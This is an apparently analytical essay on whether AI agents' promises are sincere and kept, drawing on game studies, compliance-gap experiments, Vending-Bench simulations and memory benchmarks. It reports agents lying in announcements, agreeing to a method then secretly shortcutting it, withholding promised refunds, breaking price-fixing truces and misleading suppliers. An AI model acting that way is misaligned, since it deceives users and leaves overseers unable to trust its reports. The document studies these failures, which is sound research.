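
Economists call such announcements cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and no rule enforces them. Cheap talk can still be useful when people want the same thing, as when two friends agree by phone on a café to meet in. It is less useful when one party profits from being believed. Here, the prompt gave each model the goal of maximizing its final payout and included nothing about keeping one's word.

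Many of the announcements also had the wrong content for a promise. Searle's conditions require the hearer to want what the speaker promises, but the other diners don't want someone to order the expensive dish, since ordering the cheap one saves everybody money. The selfish deviations come closest to broken promises, because they leave the group worse off than the announcement led it to expect.

The 56.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how often models break promises, but the study does show how little an announcement can affect a model's choice. In the diners game, ordering the expensive dish always gives the person who orders it a higher payoff. An agent that always ordered it, whatever it had announced, would deviate in exactly half of the situations. In the public goods game, contributing always lowers the contributor's own payoff, and an agent that never contributed would deviate in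 five-sixths of the situations, or 83%. OpenAI's GPT-5 deviated at these same rates in the two games, at every group size. Its results are consistent with it acting as it would have if it had announced nothing.

Qwen3-30B, given the same prompt and payoffs, never deviated from its announcement in the public goods game. In the weakest link game, it also kept to its announcement in more than nine-tenths of the situations where a change would have helped it and hurt nobody. It may therefore have tended to repeat the number in front of it, rather than to keep its word against its own interest.

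Shi and colleagues argue that models which deviate from announcements assigned to them would probably also deviate from announcements they wrote themselves. This isn't obvious, since people usually feel more bound by words they chose themselves.

### Planning, announcing and acting

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents chose their own words. The study used the same six games with groups of five agents, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. In each round, each agent first wrote a private plan stating what it meant to do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. After seeing all the announcements, each agent chose its action in private. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others. A game lasted ten rounds, and the researchers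 ran it 20 times for each combination of models.

Comparing the plan with the announcement, and the announcement with the action, gives four patterns. If we treat the plan as the agent's intention and the announcement as a promise, they match the four combinations of sincerity and keeping:

| Plan and announcement | Announcement and action | As a promise | Where it was most common |
|---|---|---|---|
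| Same | Same | Sincere and kept | Claude in weakest link, 100% |
| Different | Same | Insincere but kept | Claude in El Farol, 22.0% |
| Same | Different | Sincere but broken | Claude in volunteer, 34.4% |
| Different | Different | Insincere and broken | Llama in El Farol, 98.6% |

The second row is Ben, who planned to leave town without repaying his loan but then paid on time. In more than a fifth of cases, a Claude agent playing the bar game planned to announce one thing and do another, but then did what it had announced. The best choice in this game depends on how many others go, so hearing the other announcements may have changed the agent's mind. An observer who only compared the agents' announcements with their actions would have counted these agents as honest.

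The third row describes Anna, who meant to help her friend move but went to a concert instead. In the volunteer game, Claude agents often announced what they had planned and then did something else. The first round was especially bad. Every Claude and Llama agent lost $5, which happens only when nobody volunteers, so the 60% of Claude agents and 98% of Llama agents who broke their announcements had all said they would volunteer. Presumably many relied on the others' announcements while abandoning their own.

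The fourth row is harder to interpret because it includes announcements that nobody would want an agent to keep. Llama agents in the diners game broke 98.4% of their announcements by saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned an average of $2.99 each, close to the $3.00 each gets when everyone orders the cheap dish. GPT agents broke nearly as many, 96.7%, but earned $2.00, which is what each gets when everyone orders the expensive dish. Only the GPT agents had announced something the others wanted and then failed to do it.

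No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Depending on the game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 61.9% of its announcements, GPT-5.2 between 15.3% and 96.7%, and Llama-4-Maverick between 10.2% and 98.6%. Claude broke none in the weakest link game, where it had no reason to break its word because everyone earns the most if all five players put in full effort. But the payoffs alone don't guarantee that agents will keep their word. GPT-5.2 agents playing the same game broke 15.3% of their announcements and earned an average of $0.62 each, compared with $5.00 for the Claude agents.

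### How much was planned

Shi and colleagues report that when agents broke an announcement, they had usually written in their private plan that they would. Where agents broke the most announcements, this was true of more than 90% of the broken ones. If the plans are a fair guide to what the agents intended, most of the broken announcements were insincere from the start.

The pattern has more exceptions than that summary suggests. Only 4.5% of GPT's broken announcements in the volunteer game were planned, and the study's figures imply that the share was about 28% for Llama in the fishing game, 32% for GPT in the bar game and 44% for Claude in the volunteer game. In these cases the agent more often announced what it had planned and then changed course. The difference matters to someone trying to make agents more reliable, because a reminder of what it said might be enough for an agent that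 changes its mind, but would tell nothing new to one that planned to mislead everyone.

A written plan may also fail to show what caused the action. Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported for this reason, and experiments on tool calls have shown that a model's written reasoning can change to fit an act that something else caused. The software also showed each agent its own plan again before the agent made its announcement, and showed it both the plan and the announcement before it acted. An agent that reads "Your private plan: EXPENSIVE" just before choosing may follow it as it would an instruction.

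In that case, the plan would guide the action, much as a note in a diary guides a person. But the agent would have the plan only because the experimenters asked for one and kept giving it back. The first prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Without a request for a plan, an agent might lie less often, or it might never decide what to do before it speaks.

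### Two ways of closing the gap

Some groups became much more honest over ten rounds. In the diners game, Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each later round. Their trust in each other rose from 1.0 to 2.9 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Their earnings stayed close to $2.00, though, so they must have kept ordering the expensive dish almost every time. They had only stopped saying they would order the cheap one. GPT agents did something similar in the public goods game. They broke 97% of their announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, when they were earning about 5 tokens each, the amount players get when nobody contributes.

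Claude agents playing the public goods game went from breaking 100% of their announcements to breaking 8%, and their average earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07 tokens. To earn that much, they must have been putting about two tokens each into the pool by the end. The agents brought their actions and announcements closer together by changing both.

A measure that only counts mismatches between word and deed scores truthfully announcing a selfish choice the same as keeping a promise. Announcing the choice truthfully is certainly better than lying about it, but an agent that has learned to announce whatever it was going to do anyway is making accurate forecasts. A promise is useful because the promisee can count on the promisor to do something it might otherwise have been tempted not to do.

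Agents didn't always keep more of their announcements as a game was repeated. GPT agents broke 10% of their announcements in the first round of the volunteer game and 31–38% from the fourth round on. Shi and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to let others volunteer when those others seemed willing. In the diners game, GPT agents broke at least 90% of their announcements in every round and rated their trust in each other close to the minimum. On Kissine's account, "I'll do it" is a commitment by default, but not when both sides know that the hearer doesn't believe it. By the later rounds, these agents may therefore no longer have been making promises to each other.

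### When one side takes the words seriously

*When Agents Lie* also mixed the models. In the diners game, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned an average of $0.82 a round, while the GPT agents earned $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02, while the Claude agents earned $2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Letting the Llama agent speak last, after hearing everyone else, lowered its average earnings to $0.23 among the GPT agents and −$0.10 among the Claude agents.

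Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the models treat announcements. Llama behaves as if they were binding, so when the others announce that they will order the cheap dish, it orders the cheap dish too. GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order the expensive dish, and Llama pays a fifth of the bill.

The payoffs fit part of this explanation. If the GPT and Claude agents always chose the expensive dish, the Llama agent's earnings when it spoke first imply that it chose the cheap one in about a third of rounds with GPT and half of rounds with Claude. It is less clear that it did so because it believed them. Among copies of itself, Llama ordered cheaply almost every time even though those copies kept announcing the expensive dish, so it may just have a stronger tendency to cooperate. The evidence that Llama was the one deferring to what others said is also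 mixed, because in the groups with Claude, the Claude agents' orders matched the Llama agent's announcements 80% of the time, while its orders matched theirs only 55% of the time.

If the explanation is right, it is a problem for the view that a promise is a public commitment, because that view relies on shared conventions. When a Claude agent tells a Llama agent "I'll go with the cheap dish", the two may share no convention that settles whether the Claude agent has made a promise. The researchers could have helped by stating in the rules whether announcements were binding. Companies that let their agents negotiate with other companies' agents could do the same.

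When Claude and GPT played together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, both were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4, while their earnings stayed at $2.00.

### Agreeing to a method

Agents at work also agree to instructions that they then don't follow. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an assistant to open each of fifty files individually, without using scripts or other agents. The assistant replies, "Yes, I will read each file individually", and then issues a single call that summarizes all fifty.

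This is much closer to a promise than an announcement in a game is, because the user asked for a particular method and the assistant agreed to it in the first person. The assistant could have done what it said, and it was not prompted to outwit the auditor.

Shin defines the compliance gap as

CG = VCR − ACR,

where VCR is how often a model agrees to follow the instruction and ACR is how often it actually does, according to the log of its tool calls. Under default conditions, six models followed the instruction in none of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions and took the shortcut in all ten, which gives it the largest possible gap. The agreement matters as much as the shortcut here, because a model that ignored the instruction without agreeing to it would have been disobedient but wouldn't have broken its word. The six models, which also included GPT-4o and Gemini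 2.5 Flash, were well behind the best of 2026.

Compliance depended heavily on the task. Models followed instructions to keep an audit trail 97% of the time, but instructions to mask personal information only 4% of the time. When Shin took away the tools for delegating work, compliance with the instruction to read files one at a time rose from 0% to about 75%, so the models were generally able to do it. But their compliance when they had no easier option doesn't show that they intended to comply when they agreed.

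Shin also offers a theorem that the gap is inevitable when reinforcement learning rewards what a model writes without observing what it does. That assumption fits training in which people compare written replies and pick the better one. It fits less well when developers train agents by letting them act, because the reward then depends partly on whether the task succeeds. But tests of success often check only the result, so an agent that summarizes fifty files in one call may get full marks if nobody looks at how it produced the summary.

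A reward that can't detect the method doesn't favor the shortcut, so something else must make the shortcut attractive. Shin's explanation is that delegating earns the same reward with fewer actions. This is plausible, and it fits both the effect of removing the tools and the good results for audit trails, which are text that a rater can read. But it also means that the gap is avoidable, because the theorem's assumption no longer holds if developers reward a model partly on its tool log.

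A second theorem concerns detection. Shin argues that nobody can reliably recognize the gap from a model's words alone, because analysis can't extract information that the words don't contain. Nine people who read only the models' replies failed to identify any of 15 sessions in which the model had complied, and language models acting as auditors identified 40%. The amount of information in the words will vary, but an auditor would do better to read the log. The log would also be a better check on agents that claim to have reviewed files they never opened.

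None of this shows whether Claude Sonnet 4 was insincere. It might have represented the shortcut while agreeing not to take it, or it might have agreed out of habit and then picked the easiest tool. A change of mind is the least likely explanation, because it would have had to happen all ten times.

### A refund of $3.50

The best-known broken promises by agents come from a simulated business. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the model has to negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it, and deal with customers who want refunds.

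Claude Opus 4.6 offered one of these customers a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it. In reasoning quoted by Inc., it wrote that "every dollar matters" and weighed the risk of bad reviews against the time needed to process the payment. Andon Labs counted this kind of behavior as "lying to customers about refunds."

The agent broke its promise under the rules of the simulation, since it could have paid and the customer hadn't released it from the promise. Whether it also lied depends on what it intended when it made the offer, but the quoted reasoning comes from afterwards. The agent may have meant to pay and then changed its mind, or it may have written the offer because that is how people usually answer complaints.

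The reasons the agent gave do count against a firm intention. When it made the offer, it already knew what a refund would cost and that it was supposed to make money. An intention in Bratman's sense should survive unless something relevant changes, and nothing in the quoted reasoning was new. At best, the agent had the sort of weak intention Liberman thinks is not enough for a sincere promise.

### Broken truces

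Promises between competitors are harder to judge. In July 2026, Andon Labs reported on a version of the test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran machines near each other and could exchange emails. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. If Sol already intended to undercut the others when it made the proposal, its promise was plainly insincere. It probably did, given how quickly it cut its price, but nobody has published a private plan that shows this.

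Opus then lowered its price to $2.14 as well, and Sol complained to the simulated management. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian news report, says that Opus's cut also broke the agreement. That conclusion seems hasty, because each party to such a deal agrees on the understanding that the others will keep to it. Sol's price cut had probably already ended whatever Opus owed to Sol, though Opus may still have owed something to Kimi.

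TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. These counts don't show how often each agent broke its truces, because an agent that makes more agreements has more to break. Some of the 11 may also have been responses to another agent's breach. Another case looks worse for Opus. It could have emailed Kimi when it dropped a deal between them, but the Japanese site TechFeed reports that it didn't tell Kimi for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut its prices.

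Many people would say that a promise to do something illegal, such as fixing prices, creates little or no obligation to the other conspirators. Opus noted that such agreements could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed similar ones. An agent that breaks a price-fixing promise because it is illegal does not wrong its customers, but one that breaks it to sell more water at $2.14 shows that business partners can put little trust in its word, even if they had no right to rely on that promise.

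Opus 5 made no false promises of refunds, mostly because it didn't promise refunds at all. It ignored complaints that deserved a refund and paid out only $8.54 across six runs. Like the Claude agents that stopped announcing the cheap dish, it made its words match its actions by changing what it said. That change hardly helps customers who are owed refunds, such as the one with the expired chocolate bar.

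The models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026 no longer colluded on prices, but they still misled suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and that Claude Opus 5.5 misrepresented terms it had agreed with suppliers. Misrepresenting the terms differs from breaking a promise because the agent disputes what it promised. The commitment view handles this case well, since the supplier can check the emails.

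### What the instructions explain

Instructions and payoffs account for much of this behavior. In the economic games, the models' instructions were to maximize their payout. In the vending test, their instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximize their balance, according to the fan site Claude World. Bluffing at poker isn't lying, because every player knows that bluffing is part of the game. The models in the economic games could reasonably have read their instructions as allowing bluffs too, since the rules let them announce one thing and do another.

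This excuse is weaker for the refund. The customer hadn't agreed to play a game, and a human manager told to "do whatever it takes" wouldn't normally conclude that promises to customers no longer count. The instruction also gave the agent no reason to offer money it wasn't going to pay, except to keep the customer quiet.

An agent might answer that the customer didn't exist. Searle excluded words spoken in a play from his analysis of promising, and an agent that believes it is in a simulation may regard its emails as lines in a play. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* notes that a model that doesn't think it is affecting real people can use this to rationalize what it does. The refund would then be weak evidence about how the model treats real customers, but that would be reassuring only if the model can reliably tell real customers from simulated ones.

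Models given the same instructions also behave differently. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited Andon Labs' finding that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an interest in the comparison. If the finding is right, though, the instruction to make money didn't force Opus to deceive anyone, and deception wasn't the winning strategy. Later models didn't steadily improve. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Opus 4.8 "a step in the right direction" in alignment, but the later Claude Fable 5 "a step back toward the earlier models".

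Two agents can make the same honest choice for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down a price-fixing scheme because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". Opus 4.8 turned one down because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks fear of bad consequences generally explained its good conduct. As with the private plans, the reasons a model writes down may not be its real ones. If they were, the two models would probably behave differently once they believed nobody was checking, and a customer waiting for $3.50 would be more likely to get it from Sonnet.

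## Whether a promise survives a change of context

A friend who promises in the evening to wake you at 9 is the same person who phones you in the morning. It is less clear who or what is responsible for an agent's promise. Overnight, the software may reduce the conversation to a summary, and the company may switch to a newer model. We need to know what made the promise before we can ask whether it survived these changes.

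### Whose promise it is

The weights are one candidate for the promisor, since they usually stay the same from evening to morning. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes Murray Shanahan describing a similar view, on which the self is the underlying model and exists as many simultaneous instances. But the weights don't record the promise, and every user's conversation runs on them. If an agent promises the dentist's last appointment to two people in separate chats, then on this view the weights have made two promises and can keep only one. It seems more natural to say that each conversation produced its own promise, without access to the other conversation.

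David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that we talk to something tied to the memory of one conversation. He is responding to Jonathan Birch, who thinks the companion who seems to be present throughout a chat is an illusion, because a data center in Vancouver may process one step and another in Virginia the next. According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, Chalmers compares the case to an Amazon shopping cart, where you can put things in and find them later even though no single machine holds the cart.

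*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes passages in which Chalmers defines a thread as a series of running instances of a model, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. A thread can easily keep a promise such as "Once you send the file, I'll review it." The dentist reminder is harder, because if a scheduler starts a fresh session at 9 with only a one-line note, that session doesn't receive the conversation. The evening's thread has then ended, and a different one sends the message. Since nobody can promise that someone else will act, the first thread could only have promised to make sure a reminder went out.

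Replacing a conversation with a summary is a borderline case because, strictly, the model no longer receives the conversation itself. But people forget most of what they said last week without becoming someone else, so it would be odd if a thread ended whenever the software shortened its text.

Philosophers also disagree about what happens when the model changes partway through a conversation, for example because the software sends hard questions to a stronger model. On Chalmers's view, the thread continues. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues instead for the virtual instance view, on which the individual is one model running on one conversation, so a new model means a new individual. This would be a strange result for promises, though it may be right about minds, because a user could lose their claim to a promised reminder by asking a tax question hard enough to trigger a change of model.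 Congdon goes further and suggests that threads, if they exist at all, last only for a single token, which is too short to write out a promise.

Another candidate is the character the model presents, such as a helpful assistant. Shanahan and others, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), compare a chatbot to someone playing 20 questions who never picks an object. Each answer fits the earlier ones and rules out some objects, but several remain possible. In the same way, they argue, the chatbot never settles on one character.

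Suppose the chatbot says, "I've thought of an object, and I promise not to change it." On this account there is no object to keep fixed, although the chatbot could choose one by writing "teapot" in a private plan that stays in its context. A promised reminder has a similar problem. Once "I'll remind you at 9" is in the context, the context is no longer consistent with a character who refused to help, but it is still consistent with one who keeps the promise and one who forgets it.

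Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, defend a more robust view of characters. They think the user and the model create the character together, as two people playing Dungeons & Dragons create a queen and her bard, and that the character really has beliefs and intentions. On this view, the character can persist even if several models contribute to it. However, they defend this persistence only within a conversation. The assistant in a new chat may have the same name and manners but no link to the promise made yesterday.

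That leaves the whole deployment, including its memory and timers. The candidates differ in what lasts until 9 am:

| Promisor | What lasts | After a summary | In a new session | With a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | General tendencies, but no record of the promise | Same promisor | Same promisor, which needs a note | Promisor replaced |
| One conversation | Its text | Same promisor, if a summary is enough | Different promisor | Same promisor for Chalmers, different on the virtual instance view |
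| The character | A way of behaving, and the text that supports it | Same promisor, if the character stays recognizable | Similar character, perhaps with no link to the promise | Depends on how the new model plays it |
| The deployment | Saved notes, schedules and instructions | Same promisor, with its records | Same promisor | Same promisor with a new part |

For promises that outlast a conversation, the deployment is the best candidate, because it can both store the promise and act on it at 9. But it isn't obvious that a deployment has intentions. If sincerity is an intention at the moment of promising, we still have to look at the model's state when it wrote the words. And if a company runs the deployment, this view is close to the proxy view, on which the company makes the promise.

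Asking the model won't settle the matter, because training can change its answer. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models to give different answers to what "I" refers to, using 1,200 short dialogues for each answer. The dialogues stated what the model was and when it would end, but expressed no wishes or intentions. Before this training, the models judged an identical copy to be themselves in fewer than 1% of replies. Afterward, models trained to identify with their weights did so in 70% of replies and those trained to identify with their preferences in 83%, while those trained to identify with a single running process never did.

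The training also changed the models' choices. After training, those that identified with a running process rejected a proposal to end that process 52 percentage points more often. The models were only answering hypothetical questions, so we don't know whether a model that counts later sessions as itself would be better at keeping promises made in earlier ones.

### Ways for a promise to lapse

If the agent sends nothing by 9 am, the promise may have lapsed for several reasons, only some of which suggest that the agent was insincere.

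| What happened | Did the agent break its promise? | Does this count against sincerity? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten: the promise dropped out of the context | Yes | Not by itself |
| Not triggered: a note survived, but nothing brought it up at 9 | Yes | Not by itself |
| Overridden: another request came in, and the agent dropped the reminder | Yes, unless the request came from someone entitled to cancel it | Often |
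| Released: the user called it off | No | No |
| Reconsidered: the user was driving at 9, so the agent waited | No, or it has a good excuse | No |

People forget promises they made sincerely, and we usually forgive them. We are less forgiving of someone who knows they have a terrible memory and doesn't write anything down. An agent similarly knows it will forget if its context includes a notice that the software will clear the chat at midnight. If it could have saved a note and didn't, that counts against its sincerity, just as failing to use an available scheduler does.

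An overridden promise is more troubling than a forgotten one, because an agent that sincerely intends to keep its promise should resist competing requests. But an agent, like a new employee, may drop a promise because it wrongly believes that the person making the new request can cancel it. To find out which fault an agent has, we need to vary both what it remembers and who speaks to it.

### What a summary leaves out

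When the text becomes too long for an agent's context, the software shortens it, which *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls compaction. The model then receives only the shortened version.

The software has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. *KVMem* (2026) makes the problem precise. Let H₁ and H₂ be two histories and C the procedure that shortens them. If

C(H₁) = C(H₂),

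a model that receives only the shortened text cannot tell which history it came from. Suppose a user spends an evening planning a kitchen renovation and at one point asks for a reminder about the dentist. If the summary mentions only the kitchen, the agent is in the same position as one that never promised anything. No amount of good faith will recover the reminder unless the agent can look it up somewhere else.

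*Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) proposes software that extracts each commitment from a text as a separate item and then checks whether the shortened version still contains it. A commitment here is anything that later work has to respect, such as a traveler's refusal to rent a car, which a readable summary of the trip can easily blur. The same method could protect promises if the software recognizes "I'll remind you" as a commitment.

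Besides losing facts, an agent that works from a summary can misjudge what it has left to do. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), researchers stopped agents at a decision point and sampled 24 possible next actions from a summary and 24 from the full history. With the summary, the agents were worse at telling what they had finished and what remained. When the right choice was to stop, they more often carried on or wrote something unnecessary. Such an agent might send the same reminder twice.

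*Beyond Token Savings* (2026) notes, however, that agents often still complete their tasks after recent compaction methods have shortened the context substantially. This is only partly reassuring about promises, because an agent can finish the kitchen plan perfectly and never mention the dentist. The experiments scored the agents on their tasks and didn't count the promises they made to people along the way.

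### Remembering at the right moment

Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for the ability to carry out an intention at a later time or when a later event occurs. It differs from the ability to answer a question about the past. You may know that you have to buy milk and still walk past the shop.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with 1,265 tasks. In a typical task, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and later writes "I've arrived." The model should warn the user not to leave the cello behind. When asked directly about such details, such as where the cello was, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even after 100,000 tokens of conversation. But as the conversation grew, it went from giving the warning unasked over 90% of the time to under 40%. A promise's content can therefore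 still be in the context, and available to the model, without leading the model to act on it.

Most of these users never asked for a warning, so the models hadn't agreed to give one. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on versions in which the user did ask, which is closer to a promise. On tasks like the cello one, this raised its success from 57% to 100% in short conversations, and from 32% to 81% in conversations of 40,000 tokens. But when the user's last message also contained an unrelated request, success in the long conversations dropped to 41%, even though the user had explicitly asked for a warning. For example, if a user writes "I've arrived, can you translate this menu?", the model may translate the menu without mentioning the cello.

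Difficult work before the cue also makes a reminder less likely. Zhang and colleagues had a Qwen3 model attempt a competition mathematics problem first. The model gave the reminder about 76% of the time after short reasoning and 40% after the longest. Among reasoning traces of similar length, it gave the reminder more often when it had solved the problem than when it had failed.

Better recall can come with needless warnings. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with reasoning effort set to high, gave the right warning in 98% of the simplest short tasks. But when the user had already dealt with the matter, for example by taking the cello out, it correctly withheld the warning only 44% of the time. The equivalent failure for a promise would be reminding someone about an appointment they had cancelled.

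*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test called Virtual Week. An agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it chooses an ordinary activity, such as pouring coffee or making toast, and decides whether any of its 81 delayed tasks is due. Some tasks depend on the clock, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. Others depend on an event, such as an appointment slot opening online, and the agent may have to check a hidden source like its email to learn whether the event has happened. Some tasks change or get cancelled during the week.

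An agent could catch every task by doing everything at every step, so the score also penalizes unnecessary acts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts due tasks that the agent did, FP acts that weren't due, and FN due tasks that it missed. Eight models averaged 60.0% without help. They did best, at 65.1%, when they could choose to receive periodic nudges to check for changes, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% in that setup. Automatic nudges every half hour lowered the average to 57.8%, mostly because the agents did too many things that weren't due.

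Tasks announced on one day and due on another are the most like an overnight promise. The agents completed 44.6% of them without help and 50.0% with the optional nudges. A running to-do list reduced unnecessary acts from 199 to 134, but completion of these tasks fell to 37.5%. With only seven such tasks in the week and eight models, that was a fall from 25 completions to 21, so it is weaker evidence against lists than it looks. The models in both tests are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

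Neither test shows whether an agent was sincere, because nobody examined what it intended when it took on a task. The tests do show that a model can know about a task and still fail to do it on time, which could easily look like bad faith to the person waiting.

### Who says "don't bother"

An agent also has to stop acting on a promise when the right person releases it, and keep going when the wrong person tries to. Wei and colleagues tested both in October 2026 with 1,440 episodes set in a company's chat. One is the case of Alice's meeting room, here called Maple. After the assistant promises to book it, colleagues chat and ask small questions, and someone may try to cancel the booking. Then, after one or twenty more messages, an automatic notice that the agenda is final appears in the chat.

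The researchers varied the speaker, who could be Alice, her manager, a bot, a colleague Alice had asked to decide for her, or another colleague. The speaker might cancel outright, drop a hint, pass on a report that Alice had cancelled, or claim that the room was closed. In some episodes, Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all. Half of the episodes included a company policy explaining who could cancel a request.

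An agent can make two opposite mistakes here. It can drop Alice's promise on a bystander's word without checking with her, or it can book the room after she or her delegate has released it. An agent that never dropped anything would avoid the first mistake and always make the second, so the researchers had to measure both. They also needed to know how often each model dropped a promise when nobody had tried to cancel it. Without a policy, the results were:

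| Model | Dropped it though nobody cancelled | Dropped it on a colleague's or bot's word | Did it after a valid release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 64% | 61% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 8% | 18% | 67% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 8% | 19% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 31% | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 58% | 21% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 0% |

Llama dropped 61% of its promises when a bystander spoke, but it dropped about as many when nobody did, so it was mostly forgetting. The rates in the first column, where nobody spoke, are a little too high because one kind of task left out the text of an announcement, and some models reasonably asked for the text instead of posting. All of GPT-6.1 Sol's drops in that column came from this task.

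Most errors by the smaller Qwen model and Gemma involved acting on a promise after being released from it. When Alice cancelled directly, Qwen3.5 still did what it had promised in 69% of runs. In one of them it replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," then booked the room a few turns later. That reply was arguably a new promise, which the booking broke.

The larger Qwen model and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never did this, but they usually dropped the promise when someone other than Alice cancelled. The Qwen model dropped it in 89% of runs when a colleague cancelled outright and in 97% when Alice's manager did. For Sol, the figures were 83% and 100%. When a colleague only hinted at cancelling, Sol usually asked Alice, but it dropped the promise in 86% of runs after a hint from her manager. Five of the six models also obeyed a bystander who told them to go ahead after Alice had cancelled,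 in 67–100% of runs, compared with 8% for Sol.

The effect of the delay varied by model. Qwen3.8 forgot more promises after twenty intervening messages than after one, while GPT-6 Luna forgot fewer. A longer delay can also lead an agent to forget a cancellation it should never have obeyed.

The experimenters wrote the assistant's promise in advance and used the same wording in every version, so no model decided to make it. If sincerity is an intention at the moment of promising, the experiment cannot test for it. The experiment does show how a model treats a promise attributed to it in its context. A model that starts a new session with a note from the night before is in the same position, so the results still bear on whether promises last.

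### Which information helps

Wei and colleagues then gave the agents more information to find out why they made each mistake. They first added two sentences to the instructions, stating that a promise belongs to the person it was made to and that only this person or someone they name can release the agent from it. With this addition, Qwen3.8 dropped promises on a bystander's word 37% of the time, down from 64%, and Sol did so 7% of the time, down from 28%. The smaller models acted after a release almost as often as before.

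Next, the researchers removed those sentences and showed the agents a record of the open promise and the person it was owed to. The agents dropped promises on a bystander's word even less often, with Qwen3.8 at 10% and Sol at zero. But Gemma now carried out 74% of the promises Alice had cancelled instead of 53%, and Luna 37% instead of 21%. The agents relied on the record, which still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it.

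When the researchers added a line saying whether someone entitled to release the agent from its promise had done so, these errors fell to 32% for Gemma and 3% for Luna. They also fell from 63% to 24% for the smaller Qwen model, but didn't fall for Llama. So the agents that gave in to bystanders mostly needed to be told the rule or whose promise it was, and those that acted after a release mostly needed to be told that the promise had ended.

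This suggests that the larger models were mistaken about who could release them from the promise, rather than indifferent to Alice's claim. If they had been indifferent, a short statement of the rule would probably have made less difference. They seem to have treated any direct request from a colleague as enough to release them.

Letting the smaller models reason before acting had much the same effect as using a larger model. With reasoning, Gemma carried out 9% of released promises instead of 53%, but without a policy it became more willing to drop promises because a bystander said so. Reasoning helped it keep track of what had happened, but not of who was allowed to cancel a promise.

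### A ledger of promises

A real agent has nobody to maintain a perfect record for it, so Wei and colleagues had five of the models keep their own. Each could add a promise to a ledger, with the name of the person it was owed to, and later mark it as open, released, done or on hold. The software showed the model the ledger after every new message. The researchers entered the original promise, and the model was responsible for all other entries and updates.

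The ledger nearly eliminated one of the two errors. The smaller Qwen model carried out 6% of released promises instead of 67%, Gemma 4% instead of 53%, and Luna none instead of 21%. Llama improved only from 32% to 24%, because it recorded most releases but often carried out the promises anyway.

Without a policy, though, the models also recorded invalid releases. When someone with no right to cancel the promise spoke, the models recorded a release in 42–85% of runs and then dropped the promise. After subtracting ordinary forgetting, Gemma's rate of dropping promises on a bystander's word rose from 11% to 55%. The ledger preserved careless remarks from colleagues that the agent might otherwise have lost track of.

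The ledger worked best together with the policy. Luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both, compared with 49% with the policy alone and 43% with the ledger alone. The other four models scored 4 to 10 points higher with both than with the policy alone, although differences that small could be due to chance.

A promise stored in a database is of little use if the agent has to think of the promise before it can search for it. In TriggerBench, GPT-4.1 got 60% of tasks right when it had the whole conversation in its context, but only 52% when software searched the conversation for relevant passages. The search often missed the connection between messages like "I've arrived" and "I put the cello in the trunk" because they have few words in common. A system that always kept important facts in the model's context scored 62%.

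### The diary

Suppose an agent keeps its promises only because of such a ledger and would otherwise forget them all. We might then doubt that the promises are its own. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) warns that a system can appear continuous by retrieving notes, even if it has no lasting state that makes it the same agent over time.

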